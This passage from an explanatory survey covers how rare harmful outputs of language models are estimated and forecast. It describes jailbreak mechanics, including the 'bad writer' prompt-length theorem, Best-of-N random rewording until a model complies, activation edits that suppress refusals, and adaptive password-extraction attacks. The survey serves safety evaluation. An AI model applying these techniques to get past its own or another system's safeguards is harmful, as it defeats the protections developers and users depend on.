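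Suppose that each sentence typical of the bad writer multiplies the odds by e^β on average. After n sentences, the odds have grown from about α to about αe^(βn), and they are even when n is ln(1/α)/β. The theorem adds a margin. It scores behaviour from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, and assumes that the bad writer's average score is never above some negative number γ. A prompt of

n = (1/β) (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

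sentences is then enough to bring the whole model's average score below γ + ε.

The prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. If α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives about five sentences. Making the bad writer a thousand times rarer adds less than one and a half sentences. Based on experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues suggest that β is 5 to 20 and α is roughly 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹³.

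A model can always be split into two writers, because any probability distribution can be written as a mixture. The restrictive condition is that the bad writer must keep behaving badly after every possible prompt. A non-zero probability of bad behaviour does not guarantee that such a writer exists. For example, if a model produces a harmful sentence at random one time in a million, whatever came before, no prompt can raise that rate. In this model, a writer who is harmful for n sentences in a row would have a weight of only 10⁻⁶ⁿ, so the formula always requires a prompt longer than n sentences. Real models respond to context, which makes the condition more plausible for them, but it is still an assumption about how they behave.

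The theorem also requires each added sentence to be informative, however long the prompt already is. If the good writer comes to expect the same sentences as the bad one, the odds stop changing. Wolf and colleagues show that a version of the result still holds if the difference between the writers shrinks slowly enough.

This assumption is harder to justify for chat models. A well-behaved assistant also receives messages from malicious users, so a good model of such conversations can predict harmful requests followed by refusals. A harmful message from the user is then little evidence that the assistant's next reply will be harmful. For conversations, the theorem also assumes that any badly behaved sentence is more likely to come from the bad writer. Even then, the model's own polite replies are evidence for the good writer, and the user needs more text to outweigh them.

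The theorem still holds under common safeguards, but with a longer prompt. A fixed opening instruction to behave well lengthens the prompt by an amount proportional to the instruction's length. If the developer generates n replies and keeps the best-behaved one, the prompt grows by ln(n)/β sentences, or about 1.4 sentences for the best of 1,000 when β is 5. The theorem does not cover separate filters that block prompts or replies, or methods that alter the model's activations while it runs. A limit on prompt length could also protect a model if α were small enough.

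The guarantee covers only the next sentence, so a long set of harmful instructions would need its own values of α and β. Proving that a prompt exists also does not give an attacker the prompt, because the proof relies on text from the bad writer, and nobody can separate that writer from the rest of the model. An extension of the theorem shows that most sufficiently long texts by the bad writer would work, but it does not give the share of all strings, or of real users' messages, that would work.

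Wolf and colleagues used a fine-tuned copy of a model as a stand-in for the bad writer. The chat version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters stopped behaving well when prompts based on this copy reached about three sentences, the length that the fitted values predicted. An opening instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The tests covered only disagreeableness and anti-immigration statements, which are much milder than the harms that developers try hardest to prevent. They show that the mechanism can work in a real model, but not that every harmful behaviour comes from a persistent writer.

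The same experiments suggest that safety training may make a bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out. The estimate of β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the version without safety training. The required prompt length depends on ln(1/α) divided by β, so a fivefold increase in β would cancel the benefit of reducing α from one in a hundred to one in ten billion. Wolf and colleagues leave this effect as a conjecture because both estimates of β depend on the fine-tuned stand-in.

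## How can harmful outputs be measured when they are too rare to observe?

A harmful output can be rare because few prompts lead to it, or because a given prompt leads to it only occasionally. Suppose one model always gives a harmful reply to one prompt in a million and never to any other. A second model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful reply to any prompt. Both have the same average failure rate, but an attacker who finds the right prompt can make the first model fail every time. Making the second model fail would take a million attempts on average, whichever prompts the attacker used.

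If D(x) is the probability of a prompt x under a stated distribution, and H(x) is its harmful continuation mass, the average failure rate is

P = Σ D(x) H(x).

In the first model, H (the probability that a prompt gets a harmful reply) is 1 for one prompt in a million and 0 for the rest, while in the second it is 10⁻⁶ for every prompt. Most researchers study one kind of rarity at a time. Some use greedy decoding, so each prompt has only one reply, and vary the prompt. Others keep the prompt fixed and vary the reply.

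### Rare inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024) studied low-probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The task is to estimate how often a random input from a given distribution produces an output with a specified property, when this happens too rarely to measure by ordinary sampling. In their experiments, the property was that the model's most likely next token was a particular target token, so the result did not depend on a judge.

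The researchers used three small transformers, the standard design for language models, with one, two and four layers. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, random English words and fragments of Python code. Apart from a few fixed parts, the tokens in each input were independent of one another. To get reference probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each estimation method roughly 65,536 runs of the model. If a token has a probability of one in a million, that many random inputs have only a 6% chance of including at least one that produces it.

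Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution q, which makes the target more common, and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of an input, the target's probability is

P = E_q [ p(x)/q(x) · T(x) ],

where T(x) is 1 if the input produces the target and 0 otherwise, and E_q is the average over inputs drawn from q. An input that q makes a thousand times more common therefore counts for a thousandth as much. Wu and Hilton tried two versions. The first uses gradients to raise the probability of helpful tokens at each position separately. The second takes a random walk through the input space, replacing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that work only in combination. It adapts an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

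Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find an input that produces the target. For each of 65,536 inputs, its main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the last internal vector before the model computes its token scores. QLD splits each vector into a part along one important direction and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. This gives 4.3 billion artificial vectors, and QLD counts how many would produce the target.

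For example, suppose the target requires an unusual first part and an unusual remainder, and each occurs in one input in 10,000. Among 65,536 inputs, about 6.6 have the right first part and about 6.6 have the right remainder. Pairing every first part with every remainder gives 4.3 billion combinations, of which about 43 have both, so the estimate is 10⁻⁸. The estimate is correct only if the two parts vary independently.

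A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The table shows each method's average error, measured by the Itakura–Saito loss, which is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. The loss is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, and 6.7 for one ten times too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
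|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling was the most accurate method for all three models. The random walk did better on the two larger ones, probably because their outputs depend more on interactions between tokens. The estimates were still rough. On the four-layer model, the random walk was typically off by a factor of about 5, compared with 14 for a constant guess. QLD improved with more samples but levelled off at a worse score than importance sampling, which suggests that its independence assumption was the main problem.

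Wu and Hilton still see a need for methods like QLD, because importance sampling works only if it can find inputs that produce the target. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody knows how to reverse this hash, so finding an input that produces a particular value is infeasible, but the probability of that value is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Importance sampling would also miss the undetectable backdoors described earlier, since no efficient search can find the inputs that trigger them.

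### Why a different score changes the winner

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested these methods again on the same three models and eight distributions, and importance sampling came last. They object that importance sampling often finds no suitable input for the rarest targets and returns an estimate of zero. The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for such an estimate, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which would be unknown in practice. Parulekar and Liu also found that QLD's independence assumption tends to make its estimates too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

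Their alternative score stays finite for an estimate of zero. For a true probability a and an estimate b, it is

a^(α−2) ∫ₐᵇ (t − a)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The small number ε keeps the score finite, and the factor in front makes the same relative error count about equally for common and rare tokens. The value of α determines how much worse an underestimate scores than an overestimate. At α = 1.5, underestimates and overestimates count about equally, and a 100-fold error in either direction scores about 16. At α = 2, the score is the Itakura–Saito loss, apart from ε. An estimate 1,000 times too low then scores up to 992, while one 1,000 times too high scores about 6.

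The paper also proposes a new estimator that applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal vectors instead of its inputs. The estimator fits a heavy-tailed distribution to 65,536 recorded vectors and uses it to guide its random steps. It starts with 2,000 of the recorded vectors and, in each round, keeps the 40% closest to producing the target. At that rate, reaching a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds.

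The table gives the average scores without any adjustment of the estimates. Lower is better.

| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | α = 1.5, 2 layers | α = 1.5, 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | α = 2, 2 layers | α = 2, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilevel splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,020 | 857 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
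| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

The two papers are compatible. The raw estimates from importance sampling are unreliable, but a fitted formula can extract useful information from them about which tokens are rarer than others.

QLD is the better choice when underestimates are worse than overestimates, because its own estimates tend to be too high. Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors looking for catastrophic failures might prefer it for that reason. When both kinds of error count equally, splitting does clearly better on two models and slightly better on the third. The third margin is small because of the hexadecimal inputs. Without them, splitting would average 19 on the two-layer model and QLD would average 52.

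Some of these differences come from noise in the reference probabilities. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its reference value has a standard error of 48%. When the researchers removed the least reliable targets, splitting no longer beat QLD on every model, although it remained better for rare tokens with reliable references. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long per token.

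The splitting estimate also depends on the distribution fitted to the internal vectors. In a test with 12 tokens on the hexadecimal inputs, 8% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low with the default distribution, compared with 92% with a bell curve, which has thinner tails. The method can also reach internal vectors that no text produces. Parulekar and Liu therefore treat its estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than a safety certificate.

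### Rare replies to one prompt

For a fixed prompt, the quantity to estimate is the harmful continuation mass, the probability that a sampled reply is harmful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five chat models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the share of requests that received a harmful reply rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

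These figures are very sensitive to the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests, even if the model never produced a harmful one.

Sampling 10,000 replies per prompt is also expensive, so the researchers used importance sampling on the replies. They modified the model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse. To keep this modified model close to the original, they blended the two models' token probabilities and could switch back to the original after the first few tokens. If p(y) is the original model's probability of a reply y, q(y) is the modified model's probability, and h(y) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k replies is

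Ĥ = (1/k) Σ h(yᵢ) p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ).

Suppose a prompt has only two possible harmful replies, A and B, and the modified model produces them half the time. The table shows what to expect from 500 samples.

| Reply | Original probability | Modified probability | Weight p/q | Expected number | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (harmful) | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 200 | 0.04 |
| B (harmful) | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 50 | 0.01 |
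| All others | 0.9999 | 0.5 | about 2 | 250 | 0 |

The sum is 0.05, and dividing it by 500 gives the correct answer of 0.0001. With 500 samples from the original model, the chance of seeing even one harmful reply would be about 5%.

Angell and colleagues report that this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies and could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 replies. Most estimates were close to the reference values, but the reference values came from only 10,000 replies per request. Ten harmful replies in a sample of that size are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. The comparison also left out requests with no harmful replies in the reference sample. The reduction in replies is therefore well supported for probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴. The paper also lists estimates as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which a reference sample of this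 size can't confirm.

### When reweighting fails

Importance sampling can badly underestimate a risk if the modified model rarely gives the harmful replies that are most likely under the original model. In the example above, suppose the modified model gave reply A a probability of only 0.001 and reply B a probability of 0.499. Half of all samples would still be harmful, so the method would appear to work well. But in 61% of runs, A would not appear among the 500 samples, and the estimate would be about 0.00002, five times too low. If A appeared once, its weight of 0.08 would raise the estimate to about 0.00018. The estimate is correct on average over many runs, but in most runs it is too low.

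Long replies make this worse because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. If one model's probability is 10% higher than the other's at every token, the weight after 100 tokens differs from 1 by a factor of almost 14,000.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) try to control these weights while making the event more common. They train a copy of the model to produce the event more often and penalise it for moving too far from the original, with a stronger penalty when the weights become unstable. Training uses a smooth stand-in for the event, so it does not need examples of the event. They point out that Angell and colleagues' method needs such examples, which are hard to get when the event is very rare.

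The tests covered over 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹, on GPT-2 and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. One group of events was defined by whether particular tokens appeared in the output. For events in this group with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 of the true value. These events are easier to check than harmfulness, so the accuracy figures are more trustworthy, but they are less informative about harmful replies from a modern chat model.

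Other methods avoid training a second model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts techniques from statistical physics to change a text step by step, guided by a score. It separates estimating a rare event's probability from exploring what such events look like. When Yang and colleagues tested this approach, it found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

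In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They generate many replies in parallel, pause at set points, and use the model's internal activations to group the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to become harmful. They then copy replies in the groups that seem more likely to become harmful and drop some from the common groups, without changing any group's total weight.

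Suppose there are 100 unfinished replies with a weight of 0.01 each, and five look promising. The method could continue with 50 copies drawn from the promising group, each with a weight of 0.05/50 = 0.001, and 50 from the other group, each with a weight of 0.95/50 = 0.019. If three of the promising copies end up harmful and none of the others do, the estimate is 0.003. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the replies are grouped, although a poor grouping saves little or no work. If the definition of harm changes, the same samples still give an unbiased estimate. Importance sampling is less flexible, because its second model may rarely produce outputs that are harmful under the new definition.

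### Following the likely continuations

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) introduces bounded continuation analysis, which computes probabilities directly instead of sampling. The method builds a tree in which each branch is a possible next token. At each step it keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold α, or until it has kept k tokens. It stops after L tokens, and a judge labels each partial reply. The probability of a partial reply is the product of its token probabilities, and the bounded harmful mass is the total probability of the partial replies labelled harmful. All the discarded probability goes into a separate "unknown" category.

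A two-step tree shows the calculation. Suppose the first token starts a refusal with probability 0.90 and a helpful answer with probability 0.08, and the remaining 0.02 is discarded. After the helpful start, the reply becomes harmful with probability 0.70 and turns into a refusal with probability 0.25, and 0.05 is discarded. After the start of a refusal, it stays safe with probability 0.97, and 0.03 is discarded. The harmful mass is

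0.08 × 0.70 = 0.056,

and the unknown mass is

0.02 + 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 0.051.

The true harmful mass at this depth is therefore between 5.6% and 10.7%, although greedy decoding would produce only the refusal.

The paper sets α = 0.99, k = 2 and L = 8. If two tokens always covered 99% of the probability, the tree would keep at least 0.99⁸, or 92%, of the total. This guarantee does not hold where two tokens cover less than 99%. If they covered only 80% at every step, the tree would keep 17%.

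The researchers applied the method to four chat models, using 100 harmful requests. They then repeated the analysis with 18 altered versions of each request and took the highest harmful mass among them.

| Model | Harmful greedy replies | Bounded harmful mass, original requests | Highest bounded harmful mass, altered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.907 |
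| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 | 0.782 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 0.144 |

All four models look equally safe under greedy decoding, but Mistral-7B has about 50 times the harmful mass of the Qwen models and 100 times that of Llama-3.1-8B. On the altered requests, both Qwen models have more harmful mass than Mistral-7B, so a model's harmful mass on a plain request poorly predicts how it will respond when someone rewrites the request.

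The table omits the unknown mass, so its figures are lower bounds on the mass that the judge would label harmful. This matters most for the three small values, since an unknown mass of even a few per cent could contain far more harmful probability than the 0.002 to 0.004 found in the tree. The method is also unsuited to very rare harms, because it discards the unlikely tokens that may lead to them.

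Stopping after eight tokens also introduces error, because a reply that starts helpfully can still turn into a refusal. Kapoor and colleagues checked the results by sampling 100 replies to each of 540 prompts per model and grading them with a different judge. Prompts with more bounded harmful mass tended to produce more harmful replies, with rank correlations from 0.53 to 0.73. But in a search for attacks on a version of DeepSeek-R1, 73% of runs found at least one successful attack, while the candidate with the highest bounded mass succeeded in only 32% of runs. The measure is useful for choosing which prompts to investigate, but it does not reliably identify those that produce a fully harmful reply.

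### Why these estimates are not volumes

Each estimate depends on the inputs it covers, on how it decides whether an output counts, and on what it leaves out.

| Method | Inputs | What decides the result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling by Wu and Hilton | Eight artificial distributions | The most likely next token | Inputs that the search misses |
| Splitting by Parulekar and Liu | The same eight distributions | The most likely next token | Errors in the fitted distribution |
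| Reweighting by Angell and colleagues | One prompt at a time | A judge | Harmful replies that the modified model rarely gives |
| Weighted ensembles by Liu and colleagues | One prompt at a time | A scoring model and a threshold | Rare branches that a run happens to miss |
| Bounded analysis by Kapoor and colleagues | One prompt at a time | A judge | Unlikely tokens and later text |

More efficient sampling doesn't remove the judge's false alarms, which can still far outweigh a very small harmful mass.

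The methods that work on one prompt at a time also cover only a tiny part of the prompt space, and nearby prompts can behave very differently. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. Rewording a request often changed its estimated harmful mass by several orders of magnitude. Choosing the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, but fresh samples confirmed that many were real. In a test of 100 requests with 100 replies each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the worst rewordings. The study covered 7,725 rewordings, but there are about 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens.

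An average over many prompts doesn't determine the share of unsafe prompts either. The two models at the start of this section both have an average failure rate of 10⁻⁶. If a prompt counts as unsafe when its harmful mass exceeds one in a thousand, one prompt in a million is unsafe for the first model and none is for the second. Markov's inequality gives only an upper limit on the share, the average divided by the threshold, which here is one prompt in a thousand.

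In principle, low-probability estimation could measure a volume directly, because its input distribution could be uniform over all token strings of a fixed length. For a single output token in a small model, it would estimate the share of strings that produce that token. For harmful replies, it would also need a reliable judge for long texts and a way to find every important group of unsafe prompts. Even then, the result would mostly describe gibberish. Applying it to real users would require weighting each string by how often they send it, and a sample of random strings would contain almost none of the prompts they send.

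## How does the chance of a failure grow with the number of attempts?

If a prompt gets a harmful reply with probability p, the chance of seeing no harmful reply in k independent attempts is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially as k grows. For p = 1%, this chance is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000, so at least one harmful reply is almost certain by then.

Averages over many prompts fall much more slowly. In Best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker makes random changes to a harmful request and sends one version after another until the model complies. For most of the models tested, the average success rate A(k) over a set of requests roughly followed

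−ln A(k) ≈ a k^(−b).

Once most requests have produced a harmful reply, −ln A(k) nearly equals the share that have not, so this share shrinks as a power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, fitted this curve to text attacks on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The table shows the success rates that their fitted values imply for four models from 2024.

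| Model | Exponent b | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.395 | 2.6% | 55% | 91% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.312 | 3.2% | 44% | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.303 | 0.2% | 22% | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.256 | 0.2% | 14% | 55% |

If each attempt had the same 2.6% chance of breaking GPT-4o on every request, 100 attempts would all fail on only 7% of requests, compared with 45% under the fitted curve.

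### Where the power law comes from

The difference arises because some requests are much harder than others. Let f(p) be the density of single-attempt probabilities across the requests. The expected share still unbroken after k attempts is

R(k) = ∫ (1 − p)ᵏ f(p) dp.

When k is large, a request with p well above 1/k has almost certainly produced a harmful reply, so only values of p near zero contribute. For these values, (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e^(−kp). If the density near zero has the form C p^(b−1), the share becomes

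R(k) ≈ C ∫ p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp ≈ C Γ(b) k^(−b).

The substitution u = kp takes the factor k^(−b) out of the integral and leaves the gamma function Γ(b), which does not depend on k. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in k can arise only from a density of this form. A smaller b means more of the requests have a very small p.

Three invented sets of requests show how much the density near zero matters. The table gives the share still unbroken.

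| Single-attempt probabilities | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
| Spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.040 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| Density 1/(2√p) from 0 to 1 | 0.088 | 0.028 | 0.0089 |

In the first set, the density is constant near zero, so b is 1 and ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many requests unbroken. The second set has no requests with a probability below 1%, so it doesn't follow a power law. In the third set, b is 0.5. Its requests break much more easily on average, with a mean probability of one third compared with 5% in the first set, but about nine times as many remain unbroken after 10,000 attempts.

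The jailbreak data fit this explanation. The curve for each request fell exponentially, even for models whose average followed a power law. Only Llama 3 8B had an average that fell faster than any power law. It was jailbroken on every request within the limit of 10,000 attempts, so it had no group of very hard requests.

The power law holds only over a limited range of attempts. If 5% of requests can never succeed, the share of requests that have not succeeded levels off at 5%. If every request can succeed, the curve for a finite list eventually becomes exponential because the list has a hardest request. A test with 10,000 attempts cannot distinguish a success probability of zero from a probability of one in a million. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fit a distribution of success probabilities to the data, chosen so that the expected number of requests with no successes matches the observed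 number. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a straight line to the logarithms.

The jailbreak attempts were also not strictly a fixed number of independent samples, because testing stopped after a request's first success. The exponent depends on the list of requests as well as the model. Schaeffer and his co-authors suggest that power laws may be common partly because benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulties.

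The ranking of models can also change as attempts accumulate. When Angell and colleagues sampled replies repeatedly, Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but this reversed after about 1,000 samples per request. By 10,000 samples, Qwen2.5-7B's share of requests with harmful replies was about ten percentage points lower.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries in a small test

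A deployed model receives many different queries, most of them only once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict from a much smaller test how risky the worst of these queries will be. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a sampled reply to it shows a specified behaviour. When that behaviour is harm, the elicitation probability is the harmful continuation mass. A test with no failures can still be informative, because some queries have higher elicitation probabilities than others.

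The forecast has three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in the test set and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed each score.
3. Extend the line to find the score that one query in n exceeds, and convert it back to a probability.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has a probability p of at least 10⁻⁶ of producing a harmful output, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. Between these two thresholds, −ln p falls by a third. If it falls by another third each time queries become ten times rarer, one in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 0.2%, one in 100,000 at least 1.7%, and one in a million at least 6.5%.

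The straight line is an assumption with some theoretical support. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, shows that the largest of many random values often follows one of three types of distribution. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line here. The argument for expecting the Gumbel rather than the other two is an analogy with how a language model's loss falls during training.

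Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model to compute. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

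The forecasts were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. If this figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

The same line can forecast the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when each gets one reply:

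1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if each query is very unlikely to cause one. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, a million independent queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Researchers used 1,000 test queries to forecast this risk for up to 500,000 queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Checking for a fixed sentence misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and checked for a telling keyword. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but this test left less room for large errors because the smallest non-zero probability it could record was 0.2%. A more useful result is that the forecasts predicted 75% of the cases in which no early query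 reached 50% but a later one did.

Both Angell and colleagues and Parulekar and Liu suggest that better estimates of each query's probability could improve their own forecasts. Angell and colleagues also give a formula that does not require fitting a straight line. If a share F(τ) of queries have a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that the highest harm probability among n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They estimated F from 30% of their reworded requests and predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. However, an F taken directly from the test data equals 1 above the highest harm probability observed, so the formula cannot predict a higher one.

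### When extrapolation fails

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt to the model's replies. Their deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the tests. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but did not test this.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the forecast error into three main parts. The first, noise from the small number of scores, tends to make forecasts too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 value, but its rarity averaged on a logarithmic scale is closer to one in 1,800, so scores seem to rise faster with rarity than they do. This upward bias is consistent with the small share of underestimates in the original experiments.

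The second part is curvature. If the true tail bends away from the line, the forecast can be too high or too low, and the error grows the further we extrapolate.

The third part arises when the test set lacks a rare kind of query. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains a trick that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 1% chance of including one, but a deployment of a million would contain about ten. The line fitted to the other queries contains no information about the trick, so a better fitting method would not help.

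Real prompts seem to have either this problem or strong curvature. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the probability that a reply began with an offensive word, using prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 others was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. The queries in the earlier experiments came from a single set of instructions for each topic, so they may have been more alike than real prompts.

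Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model, instead of changing the forecasting method, so that a line fitted to a small sample predicts the worst scores in a larger one. On new sets of toxic prompts, the gentlest version of this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model trained on a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for example by producing the harmful text later in its reply.

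According to *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), power laws for repeated attempts can mislead in a similar way, because the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows.

### What random draws reveal about the unsafe set

The prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ form a region of the input space that shrinks as τ rises. A forecast from the highest scores extrapolates how quickly the region's measure falls. The exponent for repeated attempts instead describes the requests with probabilities near zero. Both the forecast and the exponent depend on how the tester draws the inputs, and neither determines the region's shape or its distance from ordinary prompts.

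Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, make this dependence explicit. They draw a random vector from a Gaussian distribution and use a second language model's token vectors to turn it into a prompt. Each possible token string corresponds to a flat-sided cell in the space of random vectors, and the string's probability is the Gaussian volume of that cell. The probability of a failure is then the total Gaussian volume of the cells whose prompts lead to it. They measured how often prompts caused extremely long or repetitive replies. Replacing the second model changes the cells, and therefore which prompts are likely to be drawn, and the estimates varied substantially as a result. Eshra and colleagues treat the estimates as reference values for comparing models, not as predictions of failure rates in use.

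An attacker who searches deliberately does not draw from any such fixed distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum included such attacks in a game where a model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts ended in text that a gradient-based search had optimised to extract the password. A random test set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment set of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one. Forecasts for the original model were too low.

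Jones and colleagues point out that optimised attacks are limited as evidence about ordinary use, because they can find failures too rare ever to occur there and miss failures that do occur. Unlike random sampling, these attacks also don't provide an estimate of how likely a failure is.

The formula (1 − p)ᵏ does not apply when an attacker learns from earlier attempts, because p changes between attempts. In the first section's example, the unsafe strings all begin with one ten-token phrase, and random draws from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take about 10⁵⁰ attempts to hit it. If the model's responses reveal whether each token is correct, the attacker can find the tokens one at a time, in at most 100,000 attempts each and a million in total. The measure of the unsafe set is the same in both cases.

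## Does theory say that larger networks are more robust?

A theorem known as the law of robustness implies that a network needs many parameters to fit noisy data without becoming very sensitive to small changes in its input. Other theorems show that some networks are easy to fool however wide they are. Most of these results concern how steeply a network's output changes, which affects how close an input can be to one the network gets wrong.

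### How a limit on slope protects an input

The Lipschitz constant L of a function f is the largest factor by which its output can change relative to a change in its input. It is the smallest number for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs, where ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between them.

Suppose a network chooses between two classes by the sign of f, a function with Lipschitz constant L. To change the label of x, an attacker has to bring the output from f(x) to zero, so no change shorter than |f(x)|/L can succeed. If f(x) is 0.8 and L is 4, any change shorter than 0.2 leaves the label the same. With more classes, the same argument applies to the margin, the gap between the highest score and the next highest.

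For a linear classifier, the slope is the same everywhere, so the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. For other networks it gives only a lower limit, because the steepest place may be far from x. L is also hard to compute for a deep network. A simple upper bound on L is the product of the layers' largest stretch factors, so ten layers that can each double a distance give a bound of 1,024, even if the network as a whole stretches no pair of inputs that much.

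A low L doesn't show that a network is robust unless the margin is also known. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) points out that dividing all of a network's scores by 100 also divides L by 100 but leaves every label the same. Theorems about L therefore require the network to produce fixed outputs, such as −1 for one class and 1 for the other.

### The law of robustness

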